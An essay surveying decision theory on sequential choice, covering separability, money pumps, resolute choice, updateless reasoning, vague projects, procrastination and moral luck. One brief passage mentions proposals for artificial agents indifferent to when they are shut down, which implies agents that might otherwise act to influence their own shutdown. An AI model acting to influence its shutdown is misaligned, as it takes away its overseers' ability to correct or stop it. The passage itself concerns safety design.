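By the time people reach a later choice in a series, they may have spent money, turned down options they can't get back, and taken risks that turned out well or badly. Decision theorists study such series with decision trees, which are branching diagrams that show every choice a person may face, every chance event that may affect the result, and the outcome at the end of each branch. The points where the tree branches are called nodes.

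According to the principle of separability, what is rational at a node of a decision tree depends only on the parts of the tree that the person can still reach from it. For example, two travellers on a platform can each take a slow train now or wait an hour for a fast one. One has just turned down a lift from a friend, who has driven off, while the other has only just arrived. Their decision trees for the whole morning differ, but the parts still ahead are the same. So if the travellers want the same things, separability implies that waiting is rational for both or for neither. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) assumes separability for most of the book and defends it at the end.

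### Treating every choice as a fresh start

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, showed how much follows from ignoring how people reached a node. He set three main conditions on a rule for making choices:

- Only consequences matter. If two trees make the same consequences possible, acceptable choices lead to the same consequences in both.
- What a person does at a node doesn't depend on how they got there. The rule treats the rest of the tree as a decision problem in its own right.
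- The rule covers every possible finite tree.

People can satisfy all three only if their preferences are complete and transitive and obey the independence axiom. Completeness means that they can rank any two options or count them as equally good. Transitivity means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. Independence means that if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C at the same odds. If, in addition, small changes in the odds never make an acceptable choice suddenly unacceptable, people must maximise expected utility.

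An example shows how independence follows from Hammond's conditions. A man prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo, but he prefers a ticket that gives him Oslo on heads and $1,000 on tails to one that gives him Rome on heads and $1,000 on tails. In a decision tree where the coin is tossed first, he gets $1,000 on tails and chooses between Rome and Oslo on heads. Before the toss, he prefers the plan of choosing Oslo. But if the coin lands heads, he chooses Rome, because he prefers it to Oslo. He therefore ends up with the equivalent of the ticket he liked less. Since the tree and the choice between tickets offer the same possible consequences, he has violated Hammond's conditions.

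Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, reaches similar results by asking which preferences let people avoid mistakes they could have foreseen. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, which seems small beside the price of the car. Then he realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

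In decision theory, denying backward dependence takes the form of separability. Separability is stricter than the time-slice view in one respect, because it lets a memory matter only if the memory bears on what lies ahead. The traveller who refused a lift remembers doing so, which puts her in a different mental state from the other traveller, and the time-slice view would allow that memory to matter regardless. However, Hammond lets the consequences include anything that ought to affect a decision, even regret, sunk costs or the way the person decides. If facts about the past can be part of a consequence, his conditions exclude much less than they seem to.

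### A coin toss for one treat

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) gives the best-known counterexample to separability. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. She tosses a coin, and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss it again. She refuses, because he has already had his chance.

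If she assigns a value of 10 to either child getting the treat, the toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, so expected utility theory implies that she should be indifferent between tossing and choosing. Her refusal to toss again also seems to violate separability. Another mother who hasn't tossed a coin yet has the same options of giving the treat to Abigail, giving it to Benjamin or tossing for it. Yet she should toss, while the first mother shouldn't toss again.

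The usual reply is that the two mothers face different outcomes. If the first mother gives Abigail the treat, Abigail gets it fairly, whereas the second mother would be favouring her. Gustafsson argues that a mother who prefers to toss a coin evidently cares about this difference, so it belongs in the description of the outcome. Schwarz notes that many apparent counterexamples to expected utility theory disappear once we describe the outcomes more finely.

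This kind of reply risks protecting separability from any counterexample. The traveller could say that waiting for a train after refusing a lift is a different outcome from merely waiting for a train. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. He thinks people may care whether a child got a treat fairly, but shouldn't care for its own sake whether they could once have had something better. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from separability. We have to decide which past events people may reasonably care about before we can include those events in the outcomes.

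Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why the earlier toss matters. They think that a chance of something can benefit people even if they don't get it, and that a 50% chance can be worth more than half as much as the thing itself. If the mother tossed again whenever Abigail won, Benjamin's overall chance would be 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 and Abigail's only 1/4, so a second toss would undo the fairness of the first. Another possible explanation is that the treat became Abigail's when the coin landed, so Benjamin no longer has any claim to it.

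In their own example, the chooser has more incentive to ignore the coin. She can give a good to one person, or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets it, at a small cost to the winner. She prefers the toss because it is fairer. But once the coin has landed, she could avoid the cost by giving the good to the person who wasn't in the draw. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this would take back the chances she gave the other two. That seems right, since those chances would have meant little if she was always going to cancel them. They acknowledge that if outcomes specify only who gets what, she is choosing on the basis of a past benefit by sticking to the result, which Hammond's principle forbids. If outcomes also include the chances people had, she formally complies with the principle, though perhaps not with the idea behind it.

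They don't think that every earlier risk matters in this way. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red, with a known chance of 1/3, than on black, with a chance anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Suppose they then learn that the ball drawn isn't green, and can choose their bet again. The chance of red is now anywhere from 1/3 to 1, so they can no longer prefer red for its known chance. Nobody benefits if they stick to red just because its chance used to be known, and they would be ignoring what they have learned.

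A common argument for separability is that people who violate it will do badly by their own standards in some series of choices. Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that this argument can't show that their choices are irrational if they value features of a risky prospect for their own sake, and not just for what the prospect may lead to. For example, the mother can't do better by her own standards if she ignores the coin, because a fair chance for each child is part of what she wants.

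Her reason still depends on what she believes. If she wrongly remembered tossing the coin, giving Abigail the treat would be just as rational, although Benjamin would have been denied his fair chance. So her case counts against a narrow version of separability, but it doesn't show that the past matters directly.

### Three ways of going through a tree

The mother is content to do what she planned, but people often want to change course halfway. In an example adapted from Ahmed's *Rational choice*, a woman is going to a party the night before an early flight. She would most like to have one glass of wine, and would rather have none than two, but she knows that after one glass she will want another. She first chooses whether to accept a glass and, if she does, then chooses whether to have a second.

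| Way of choosing | First glass | Second glass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | accepts | accepts | two glasses |
| Sophisticated | refuses | no offer | no wine |
| Resolute | accepts | refuses | one glass |

A myopic chooser does whatever seems best at each node without considering whether she will stick to her plan. She accepts a glass because she means to have only one, and ends up with the result she least wanted. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and takes it as given. Using backward induction, she starts at the end of the tree, sees that she would accept a second glass, and concludes that her real choice is between two glasses and none. A resolute chooser makes the best plan and carries it out.

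Edward McClennen defends resolute choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, he agrees with Gauthier in judging whole ways of deliberating, not single actions, by how well they serve a person's concerns. The resolute woman gets the evening all three wanted beforehand. The sophisticated woman would pay the host to serve her only one glass, although only her own later choice would keep her from stopping at one.

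Resolute choice conflicts with separability. Another guest arrives late with no plan, and someone hands him a glass of wine. Once he finishes it, he has the same preferences and options as the woman. If separability is correct, it can't be rational for him to have a second glass and irrational for her. McClennen holds that her plan can make that difference.

Gustafsson objects by asking what the plan does to her. If it stops her wanting a second glass, she is doing what she now prefers. If it makes her unable to take one, she is like Odysseus tied to the mast, and her decision tree should have included the option of tying herself up. She might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because merely having made a plan doesn't give anyone a reason to carry it out. The remaining possibility is that she wants the second glass, could take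 it, and refuses it against her own preference.

Many readers will still think she should refuse, but as with the man who planned to stop reading at eleven, an early start may be enough reason to do so even without the plan. A better test is a choice that her present reasons do not settle.

### Trading down without a bad trade

People with incomplete preferences can face such a choice. The encyclopedia describes Kay, who can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children (A) against a two-month painting course (B). She prefers a seven-day holiday (A-plus) to A, but she can't rank A-plus against B either. So she isn't indifferent between A and B, because if she were, the extra day would make her prefer the holiday.

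Suppose Kay has A-plus, seven days at the beach. Someone offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A, six days at the beach. Neither swap gives her an option she likes less than the one she gives up, but if she accepts both, she ends up with six days when she could have kept seven.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, because it can leave people paying for something they could have kept for free. The same kind of loss can also happen without a trader. Broome imagines that Abraham can't rank obeying God against saving his son Isaac. Setting out to sacrifice Isaac then seems permissible, and so does turning back at the foot of the mountain. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because by then Abraham has damaged his son's trust in him.

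Hedden could compare Kay's two trades to the choices of two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as he did with the woman who lost money to the bookmaker. Gustafsson answers that the prisoners have a problem because they want different things. Kay has the same preferences throughout, and she knows about the first trade when she makes the second, so she should be able to coordinate with herself. This answer works better for Kay's case than for Hedden's original example, in which the woman's opinions about the shares changed between the bets.

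Gustafsson thinks that if nothing is wrong with Kay's preferences and beliefs, at least one of the trades must be irrational. A requirement that applied only to the whole sequence would not help her, since at any moment she can make only the choice in front of her. He concludes that the first trade is the irrational one, because by the time of the second, A-plus is gone and having given it up is a sunk cost.

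In 2016 Gustafsson thought that the first trade was irrational only if Kay went on to make the second. He has since rejected this view because it implies forward dependence, meaning that whether her first choice was rational would depend on what she actually did later. He now thinks that if trading away A-plus is irrational, it is irrational even if she then keeps the painting course, although what she expects to do later can still affect whether the trade is rational.

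Ahmed's theory also allows Kay to avoid the loss by being careful at the start. Let R(T) be the set of outcomes that a person's choices might lead to in tree T, and let M(T) be the set of outcomes that the person would be willing to pick if all the outcomes in T were on one menu. Then:

- Ahmed requires that R(T) ⊆ M(T), so that people never end up with something they wouldn't have picked from the menu.
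- Hammond requires that R(T) = M(T), so that they might also end up with anything they would have picked.

From a menu of A-plus, A and B, Kay would pick A-plus or B, but never A. If she swaps A-plus for B, she may go on to accept A, so Ahmed's condition requires her to keep A-plus. But then she can't end up with B, which she would also have been happy to pick from the menu, so she violates Hammond's condition. Swapping would violate it too, because she might end up with A. She therefore can't satisfy Hammond's condition as long as she also obeys separability, which is one way to see why Hammond's conditions rule out incomplete preferences.

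Ahmed doesn't think violating Hammond's condition is a fault. Imagine a committee that has three equally suitable candidates and must eliminate them one at a time. It always starts with the one whose name comes last in the alphabet. That candidate never gets the job, though the committee would have been happy to appoint them. The procedure may be unfair, but a committee that only wants a suitable colleague always gets one. Kay's caution similarly excludes an outcome she would have accepted but never leaves her with one she wouldn't.

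### Never taking something worse than what you turned down

Kay can stay safe without giving up the painting course by following the rule of never taking something worse than what she has turned down. Once she has swapped A-plus for B, she can't accept A under this rule, because A is worse than A-plus. She can then end up with A-plus or B, but not with A. These are the same outcomes she would have picked from the menu.

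The rule achieves this by giving up separability. Suppose Maria has the same preferences as Kay but won her place on the painting course in a raffle. Both now have B, and someone offers each of them A. The rule allows Maria to accept but forbids Kay from doing so, only because she once turned down a longer holiday.

Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen use rules of this kind in work on artificial agents. Thornley proposes designing agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they won't give anything up to influence which happens. These agents would have incomplete preferences, and the rule would stop them from trading down as Kay did.

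The main objection to the rule is that it gives weight to a sunk cost. Kay can no longer have the seventh day, so it is unclear why that day should affect whether she now takes six. Gustafsson makes this objection to a similar requirement, that people follow their plans unless they prefer not to. He admits that this requirement never makes anyone act against a preference, and that it would block his own argument, based on a longer series of offers, that preferences must be complete. But he sees nothing irrational in breaking it. If Kay has no preference between A and B, there seems to be no reason she shouldn't take A.

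Following the rule is easier to defend than drinking Kavka's toxin, because it never requires Kay to take something she likes less than an alternative. She may keep B, as anyone may who has no preference between two options, but this doesn't show that she must. If she knows that she has a firm habit of following the rule, she can predict that she will keep B and so can safely make the first trade, even if breaking the habit wouldn't be irrational. Maria and Kay may therefore have good reason to follow different policies, while taking A would be no more irrational for one than for the other.

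The rule also needs limits. Kay may have turned down a seven-day holiday ten years ago, but that can hardly forbid her every six-day holiday since. A defender of the rule has to say where one series of choices ends and another begins. Someone who accepts separability doesn't face that question, because they treat every choice as a new beginning. Kay also can't follow the rule if she forgets what she turned down. A time-slice theorist could accept a version that applied only to remembered refusals. That version would also forbid Maria to take A if she falsely remembered giving up A-plus.

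### Policies chosen before the evidence

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory departs further from separability. It judges an act by whether it belongs to the policy that would have been best before the evidence arrived. The standard illustration is Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. A stranger who predicts people's actions very accurately tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks a woman for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. She learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

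If his predictions are always right, a policy of paying has an expected gain of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing has an expected gain of zero. Updateless decision theory therefore recommends paying. But the woman knows that the coin landed tails, so paying will cost her $100 and bring her nothing. If separability is correct and she cares only about her money, she should refuse. She also has no earlier plan to keep to, as a resolute chooser would have, because she learned of the offer only when it was too late to win.

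Like Hedden, DiGiovanni objects to this kind of reasoning on the grounds that a person before and after receiving evidence is in effect two decision makers. The later one should do what is best given what she knows now, even if her choice and an earlier one together lead to a loss.

DiGiovanni's main example is Transparent Newcomb. A woman sees two open boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other $1 million. A reliable predictor put the million there only because he predicted that she would leave the $1,000. Before she saw the boxes, she had good reason to want to be someone who would leave it. But now she can see the million, and leaving the $1,000 won't make the million any more likely to be there.

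A defender of updateless decision theory can say that she is choosing a policy, and that leaving the $1,000 is part of the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that this policy makes the most money only from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know what is in the boxes, so the defense assumes what is in dispute. Merely intending to leave the $1,000 doesn't bind her to leave it. If her earlier self could have bound her, that self should have done so, and a time-slice theorist can agree.

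Joe Carlsmith argues for the other side using Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue him only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach the city. In the desert, he would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his arm if he didn't pay. Carlsmith wonders why the hitchhiker shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. To DiGiovanni, this is like asking why the hitchhiker's mother, who wants him to live as much as he does, shouldn't burn $5 because the driver demands it after her son is safe. The comparison is apt if the hitchhiker's later self is as separate from him as his mother is. But someone who thinks that a person should act on a single policy throughout their life will deny that his later self is that separate.

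DiGiovanni's argument is stronger where nobody could have benefited from a commitment. Some people use updateless reasoning to support views about what to infer from one's own existence, although before they existed there was nobody who could have wanted to bind them. In the counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the woman existed before the toss and would have wanted to be someone who pays. But as with Parfit's threat-ignorer, this leaves open whether acting on that disposition is rational.

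Updateless decision theory rejects separability, but it needn't make rationality depend directly on the past. Suppose another woman falsely remembers the stranger's explanation and the coin toss, and otherwise has the same evidence as the first. If both work out the best policy from the same starting opinions, the theory recommends that both pay. Its advice to them could differ if each started instead from opinions she once held. But Hedden's uniquely rational prior is the same for everyone, so someone who starts from it could accept both updateless decision theory and the time-slice view, and still hand over the $100.

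## Projects that take many steps to complete

Decision trees divide a person's life into separate choices. Sergio Tenenbaum thinks a theory of instrumental rationality should start from what people do over longer periods, such as baking a cake or writing a book. In *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), he primarily assesses the pursuit of an end, while other theories begin with momentary preferences, intentions or decisions. His main principle is that people who pursue an end must pursue sufficient means to it. He argues that this principle rules out pursuing ends they can't achieve together.

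Most of our ends are indeterminate, meaning we don't settle in advance everything that would count as achieving them. A woman baking a cake has probably not decided exactly how good it must be or when it must be ready. After whipping the eggs, she stops to listen to the radio. If she listens for too long, the eggs will collapse, but no single extra second would ruin the cake. She might therefore prefer, at every moment, to listen for one more second. If she always acts on this preference, she won't bake a cake.

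Tenenbaum concludes that rationality must permit people to pass up what they would most like to do at the moment for the sake of an indeterminate end, and must require them to use some of these permissions, though not any particular ones. So a person's rationality over a stretch of time does not supervene on their rationality at each moment in it. Someone could be rational at every moment of an afternoon but not over the afternoon as a whole.

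### A day off in March

Ruth and Ellen each want to write a novel this year. Each needs roughly 200 days of work to write a good enough one, which leaves about 165 days for other things. On 12 March they have done the same amount of work and are in the same state of mind, and each takes the day off to go walking. By the end of December, Ruth has worked 205 days and finished her novel, while Ellen has worked 120 days and written half of hers. Ellen wasn't ill and never gave up the idea of finishing, but she took too many days off.

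The walk didn't prevent Ellen from finishing her novel. Even if she had written nothing by 12 March, she would still have had 294 days left. It is hard to say that any later day off prevented it either. She could have accepted a slightly shorter novel or a more hurried ending, so one more day off never seems to make the difference. If a novel took exactly 200 days, she would eventually have needed every remaining day, and taking the next one off would clearly have been a mistake. Tenenbaum allows that there might still have been a day off that made finishing impossible, as long as she had no way of knowing which it was.

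We could conclude that Ellen's idle summer makes her walk in March irrational, although Ruth's walk was rational. The rationality of a single action would then depend on later events, which is forward dependence. Or we could conclude that Ellen was irrational over the year as a whole, but not on 12 March or any other single day.

Tenenbaum holds the second view. In *The Vice of Procrastination*, he calls a project "top-down independent" if someone pursuing it could make a set of choices, none of them irrational, and still be irrational for having made them all. He thinks most projects are like this. When a writer procrastinates and never finishes a novel, none of the momentary choices is irrational in relation to the novel, and the procrastination consists in not having written it.

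Some of Tenenbaum's remarks sound more like the first view. He describes a writer who spends the first days of a project on football and email, then adopts a stricter schedule and finishes. He says that whether any of this counts as procrastination depends only on the result, and that if the result is acceptable, "every sin is forgiven". So later events affect whether we can call those early days procrastination. But it doesn't follow that failure would have made the writer's choice on each of those days irrational, and Tenenbaum denies that it would. Similarly, a last-minute goal can make the first half of a football match part of a victory without making any pass in that half better.

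Tenenbaum's blog post *Rational Powers in Action II* distinguishes his theory from both sides of the usual debate. It isn't a time-slice theory, because it holds that whether someone rationally pursued writing a book from 2010 to 2020 depends on what they did throughout the decade. But it also doesn't make the rationality of a present attitude depend on earlier attitudes. If he is right, the case of Ruth and Ellen is a counterexample to Moss's claim that whether people are rational over a year merely follows from whether they are rational at particular times. The case doesn't contradict the narrower claim that what is rational on 12 March depends only on the person's state of mind that day.

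Whether Ellen's year was irrational also depends on whether she keeps her end. She could have avoided irrationality by sincerely giving up the novel in June, because Tenenbaum's principles don't forbid people to abandon an end unless it is a means to another end they still have. Sarah Paul objects that some ways of giving up seem defective in themselves. For example, a coward who drops every end as soon as it becomes dangerous never fails to take the means to an end he still has. In *Rational Powers in Interaction* (2023), Tenenbaum replies that the coward has a limited capacity to pursue ends but doesn't act irrationally. He compares this to his own odd way of holding a pen, which prevents him from using fountain pens but doesn't spoil what he writes with other pens.

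### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn (1990) gave the sharpest version of the problem in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. He imagined someone who wears a device that delivers a constant electric shock. In the version that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the device starts at zero, and she receives $100,000 each time she turns it up by one setting. She can never turn it down, and she will wear it for a very long time. She can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so the money seems well worth each increase. But the highest settings are agonising, and if she reached them, she would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

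Her preferences are circular, which makes them irrational under standard decision theory and would expose her to a money pump. Yet they seem ordinary, since most people would rather have more money than less, and most wouldn't accept any sum for years of torture.

Defenders of the standard theory say there must be a setting at which she should stop. If a thousand increases together do more harm than the money is worth, the average increase does more harm than its share of the money is worth. She might answer that an increase she can't feel does her no harm. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy therefore suppose that she first tries the settings many times in random order and describes each one. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next 4 percent. They argue that she should take this as evidence that the second hurts slightly more, and that she should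 eventually refuse the money.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how the pain feels now, not how she would describe it on other occasions. They also point out that the same puzzle arises without any hidden differences. Suppose each cigarette has an independent chance of 1 in 100,000 of causing cancer. Someone who smokes 20 a day for about 27 years will smoke 200,000, and the chance that at least one of them causes cancer is about 86 percent. The smoker may think that no amount of pleasure from smoking is worth such a risk, but that the next cigarette is worth its tiny risk. Since every cigarette offers the same pleasure at the same risk, the next one is never less worth smoking than the last.

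Their own solution begins with a one-off choice. Suppose a man's bad back already hurts as much as the device does at setting 400. A company offers him $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will raise his pain to the level of setting 401, and he can't feel the difference. If 400 is the last setting at which the self-torturer may stop, the standard theory implies that he must refuse, since he faces the same increase in pain for the same money. That seems absurd. Tenenbaum can say that the man may accept and that the self-torturer may stop at 400, or at many earlier settings, because her series of choices, unlike his single choice, threatens her goal of living a relatively painless life.

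The self-torturer differs from the man because she expects more offers. If she wrongly believed that the next offer was the last, she would have as much reason as he does to accept it. Her choice depends on what she believes about the future, not on what later happens.

Predictions also matter to the more common solution, which White (2017) describes as adopting a reasonable plan about when to stop and sticking to it. Bratman suggests that a self-torturer who has planned to stop at setting 25 should ask what will happen if she goes further. If she will probably continue to the top setting, she should stop now. Tenenbaum asks why she should expect to continue that far when she may be able to stop at 27. Erasmus Mayr answers that a significant risk of not stopping in time is enough, because the agony at the top gives her a strong reason to stop at 25. That seems right, but someone who had never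 made a plan would have an equally good reason to stop there. White thinks that both the plan-based approach and that of Tenenbaum and Raffman are incomplete.

Luke Elson doubts that we can learn anything special about rational choice from vagueness. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, he says that Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument doesn't extend to most vague projects and fails even for the self-torturer. He compares such cases to the sorites paradox. If removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, we could remove every grain and still have a heap. Something is wrong with this reasoning, even though each step seems harmless. If "one more day off won't stop me finishing" is a premise like the one about the heap, its plausibility is no reason to abandon the standard theory.

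Another objection is that people's aims are usually a matter of degree. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) calls it strange to suppose that a writer aims only to reach some vague level that counts as enough. Perhaps each day off makes Ellen's novel slightly worse or later, and she should have stopped taking days off when the harm outweighed the pleasure. Some of her days off would then be irrational after all. The actual harm from a day off in March may depend on how much she works in the summer, but on 12 March she can only estimate that, and Ruth's estimate is the same.

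### Whether the fault lies in particular moments

In *Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably Over Time*, Chrisoula Andreou (2023) agrees with much of Tenenbaum's theory but questions whether someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Andreou distinguishes what people complete in a moment from what they are doing at that moment. Someone who has just turned on the oven is already baking a cake, even if the kitchen burns down soon afterwards. Likewise, Ellen may already be frittering away her year during an idle afternoon in August, even if that afternoon does her novel no harm. If so, she is irrational that afternoon, even if an unexpected change of heart in September saves the novel.

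Tenenbaum thinks frittering away a life is more like killing someone than like crossing a street. We can be crossing a street and never reach the other side, but we can't have been killing a man who survives, except in a figurative sense. Similarly, people haven't been frittering away their lives unless they end up doing so. Whether Ellen was frittering away her life in August therefore depends on what happens in the autumn. Because this isn't settled in August, Tenenbaum infers that she can't be accountable for it then. He thus accepts that later events can change what she was doing without accepting that they change whether she was rational at the time.

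Andreou's view better fits some of the ways people talk. A man who stops drinking at forty may say that he was wasting his life until then, though Tenenbaum could reply that he did waste his thirties. Neither view distinguishes Ellen's walk on 12 March from Ruth's. For Andreou, what Ellen is doing at a moment depends on capacities and dispositions she already has, and Ruth has the same ones at that point.

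Andreou also thinks Tenenbaum is wrong to let people stop at any acceptable result. It seems irrational for the self-torturer to settle for a satisfactory life at setting 0 if she would consider her life at setting 20 great. Tenenbaum doubts that labels like "satisfactory" and "great" apply to combinations of money and pain. He thinks the self-torturer can decide that she wants a significant amount of money and no more than a little pain, and stop where she has both.

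Tenenbaum and Andreou also disagree about Larry, who can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. He spends $200 on football equipment, then changes his mind ten minutes later and has to spend another $200 to prepare for life at home. Tenenbaum doesn't consider this irrational unless repeated changes of mind would leave Larry with too little money. Andreou thinks Larry has gone wrong, because he could have had the same life without wasting the first $200. Even if Andreou is right, buying the equipment may have been sensible at the time.

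Mayr's main objection is that a principle of rationality should be able to guide people while they act. Someone who wants to finish *War and Peace* on holiday may prefer to go swimming each time he considers reading. Tenenbaum's principle requires only that he read often enough, which doesn't help him decide whether to read now. Gustafsson made a similar point about requirements that apply only to a whole sequence of trades. Tenenbaum answers that we sometimes need no more guidance than this. A skydiver at the open door of a plane has to jump soon, but no theory could specify the instant at which she must bend her knees.

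The writer who wastes the first days of work on a novel and later reforms is harder for Tenenbaum to explain. He says this writer was rational throughout, whereas Mayr thinks the writer was irrational at first and then corrected the fault. If the early days were acceptable only because of the later reform, the writer couldn't have known at the time whether they were acceptable. Tenenbaum asks how the pursuit of the novel could have been irrational when it led, not by luck, to a finished novel.

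Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge the early days by what the writer had reason to expect at the time or by what happened later. If the writer had good reason in the first week to expect the idleness to continue but did nothing about it, they took a needless risk, and we can criticise that whether or not they ever finished the novel. Tenenbaum can accept most of this criticism, since he says that people who expect to waste their time must adopt stricter policies, such as staying off social media until they have written a thousand words. But he can't easily explain why success should excuse a writer who expected to waste time and adopted no such policy.

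John Brunero argues that a person can be irrational before a project has properly begun. A woman intends to swim in a race tomorrow and knows that she must register online before registration closes, which it is about to do, but she doesn't intend to register. She has done nothing yet to prepare for the race, so it is hard to identify a pursuit over time to criticise. Yet her attitudes already conflict, like those of Broome's traveller, who intends to visit Venice but not to buy a ticket. Tenenbaum replies that if she has even turned down a party because of the race, she has started pursuing it. If she has done nothing at all, he suggests that the conflict may really be among her beliefs about what she will do. His first answer is plausible, but in the second he concedes that a person's state at a single moment can be incoherent regardless of the rest of the project.

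### Ends that may be out of reach

In the examples so far, Ruth and Ellen have known how to write a novel. Paul points out that people often pursue ends, such as a competitive career, without knowing any means that would be sufficient. Tenenbaum says that these people are doing something different, which is trying to have the career. Paul finds this artificial. A woman who is trying to finish a marathon won't stay out all night beforehand, because that would stop her from finishing, even though she could stay out and still try.

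Tenenbaum thinks acting with knowledge must differ from acting under uncertainty because different principles govern them. People who know how to achieve an end must do something sufficient to achieve it, but people who are uncertain needn't always do what is most likely to work, since that might interfere too much with their other ends.

Brunero tests this answer with a head of department, Patty, who wants permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on principle and instead lobbies a committee, which may fail. Tenenbaum can say that she is rational because lobbying is sufficient for trying. But suppose she could also get permission by collecting some papers from the mathematics building, and stays away only because she has a phobia of it. Brunero objects that, by the same reasoning, she would be rational here too. Tenenbaum thinks this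 depends on how the phobia affects her. If it makes the visit so unpleasant that she adopts the end of avoiding the building, he sees no instrumental irrationality. If she stays away against her better judgement, he says he isn't sure how his theory should treat the case.

Tenenbaum's principle raises another question about the future, because he prefers to state it in terms of what people know. On that version, as Paul observes, a thirsty man who drinks petrol because he thinks it is water fails to exercise his instrumental rationality. Suppose Ruth and a neighbour have equally good plans in March, but in November a fire destroys the neighbour's manuscript and all her copies. The neighbour can't have known in March that her plan would produce a novel, since it didn't. If successful reasoning requires such knowledge, the success of her reasoning in March depends partly on the fire. However,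 Tenenbaum doesn't count people as procrastinators when unexpected obstacles stop them. He also says that little in his theory depends on using knowledge instead of belief. If the principle is stated in terms of belief, the fire makes no difference to how well either woman reasoned in March.

### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) describes a case in which a person's later conduct seems to settle what he should do now. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and nobody is better qualified. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though he could. This would be worse than declining, because if he declined, the editor could ask someone else.

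Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he ought to decline to write the review, because we should judge an option by what would actually happen if he took it. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. They object that actualism lets him use his own laziness as an excuse. Actualists reply that if he follows the possibilists' advice, the editor will end up with no review.

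Jackson and Pargetter also hold that the professor ought to accept and write the review, even though he ought not to accept. They think a whole course of action can be right when its first step is wrong, whereas Tenenbaum thinks a whole course of action can be irrational when every step is rational. But only the actualists let later conduct decide whether a single step is right. Strictly, whether the professor ought to accept depends on what he would do if he accepted, which can matter even if he declines.

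What he ought to do in this sense may differ from what is rational given what he can predict. Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he would write it, accepting has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he should decline. Accepting is better only if he thinks the chance is above 60 percent.

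Suppose two professors have the same evidence about themselves, and both agree to write a review despite putting the chance that they will write it at 30 percent. One does nothing. The other breaks a leg, is stuck at home and writes an excellent review out of boredom. Given what they could predict, both made the same bad decision, though an actualist who goes by the facts can say that only the second was right to accept. For accepting to be rational, the second professor needed some reason to expect the review, and the unforeseen fracture didn't provide one.

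The same distinction applies to Ellen. If she knows on 12 March that taking one day off usually leads her to lose a month, she has a good reason to stay at her desk. A more disciplined writer, who knows she will be back at work in the morning, can go walking. Their forecasts differ, so they are not a matched pair, and on the time-slice view it can be rational for them to act differently.

People can still find it hard to know how far to treat their own future conduct as something to predict. Tenenbaum says that people who expect to act irrationally should take this into account as they would a chance of rain. He adds that this can feel like cheating. A woman who gives up skydiving because she predicts that she will be too frightened to jump is treating something partly up to her as a fact about the world. But if she ignores her fear completely, she may pay for the flight and then not jump.

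## Success and failure as justification after the fact

Professor Procrastinate can at least estimate how likely he is to write the review. In "Moral Luck" (1976, revised 1981), Bernard Williams argued that people sometimes have to make the most important choices of their lives without any good basis for such an estimate, and that only the result can then justify those choices. Lang notes in *Gauguin's lucky escape* (2018) that Adam Smith anticipated the problem in 1759, but that the modern debate began with a symposium between Williams and Thomas Nagel, and that Williams coined the phrase "moral luck".

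### Gauguin and Anna Karenina

Williams loosely based his main example on the painter Paul Gauguin. His Gauguin leaves a family who badly need him so that he can live in a way that will let him really be a painter. He knows what his leaving will do to them, and it troubles him. Nobody can tell in advance whether he has the gift. Williams holds that in this situation "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself".

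It is hard to find a rule that could justify Gauguin on the day he leaves. If the rule allows great artists to neglect their families, he can't yet tell whether it applies to him. If it allows this to anyone who is convinced of their own greatness, it favours the deluded. Williams thinks that requiring the conviction to be reasonable doesn't help much, because it is unclear what would make it reasonable, and he doubts that consulting professors of art would settle the matter.

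If Gauguin injures himself on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again, he has left his family for nothing, but he hasn't found out that he was wrong about his talent. Williams calls this bad extrinsic luck, because its cause lies outside the project. Whether Gauguin turns out to be a gifted painter is a matter of intrinsic luck. He needs both kinds of luck to succeed, and so to be justified. He is unjustified if he paints for years and proves to have no gift, but if the injury stops him, he is neither justified nor unjustified.

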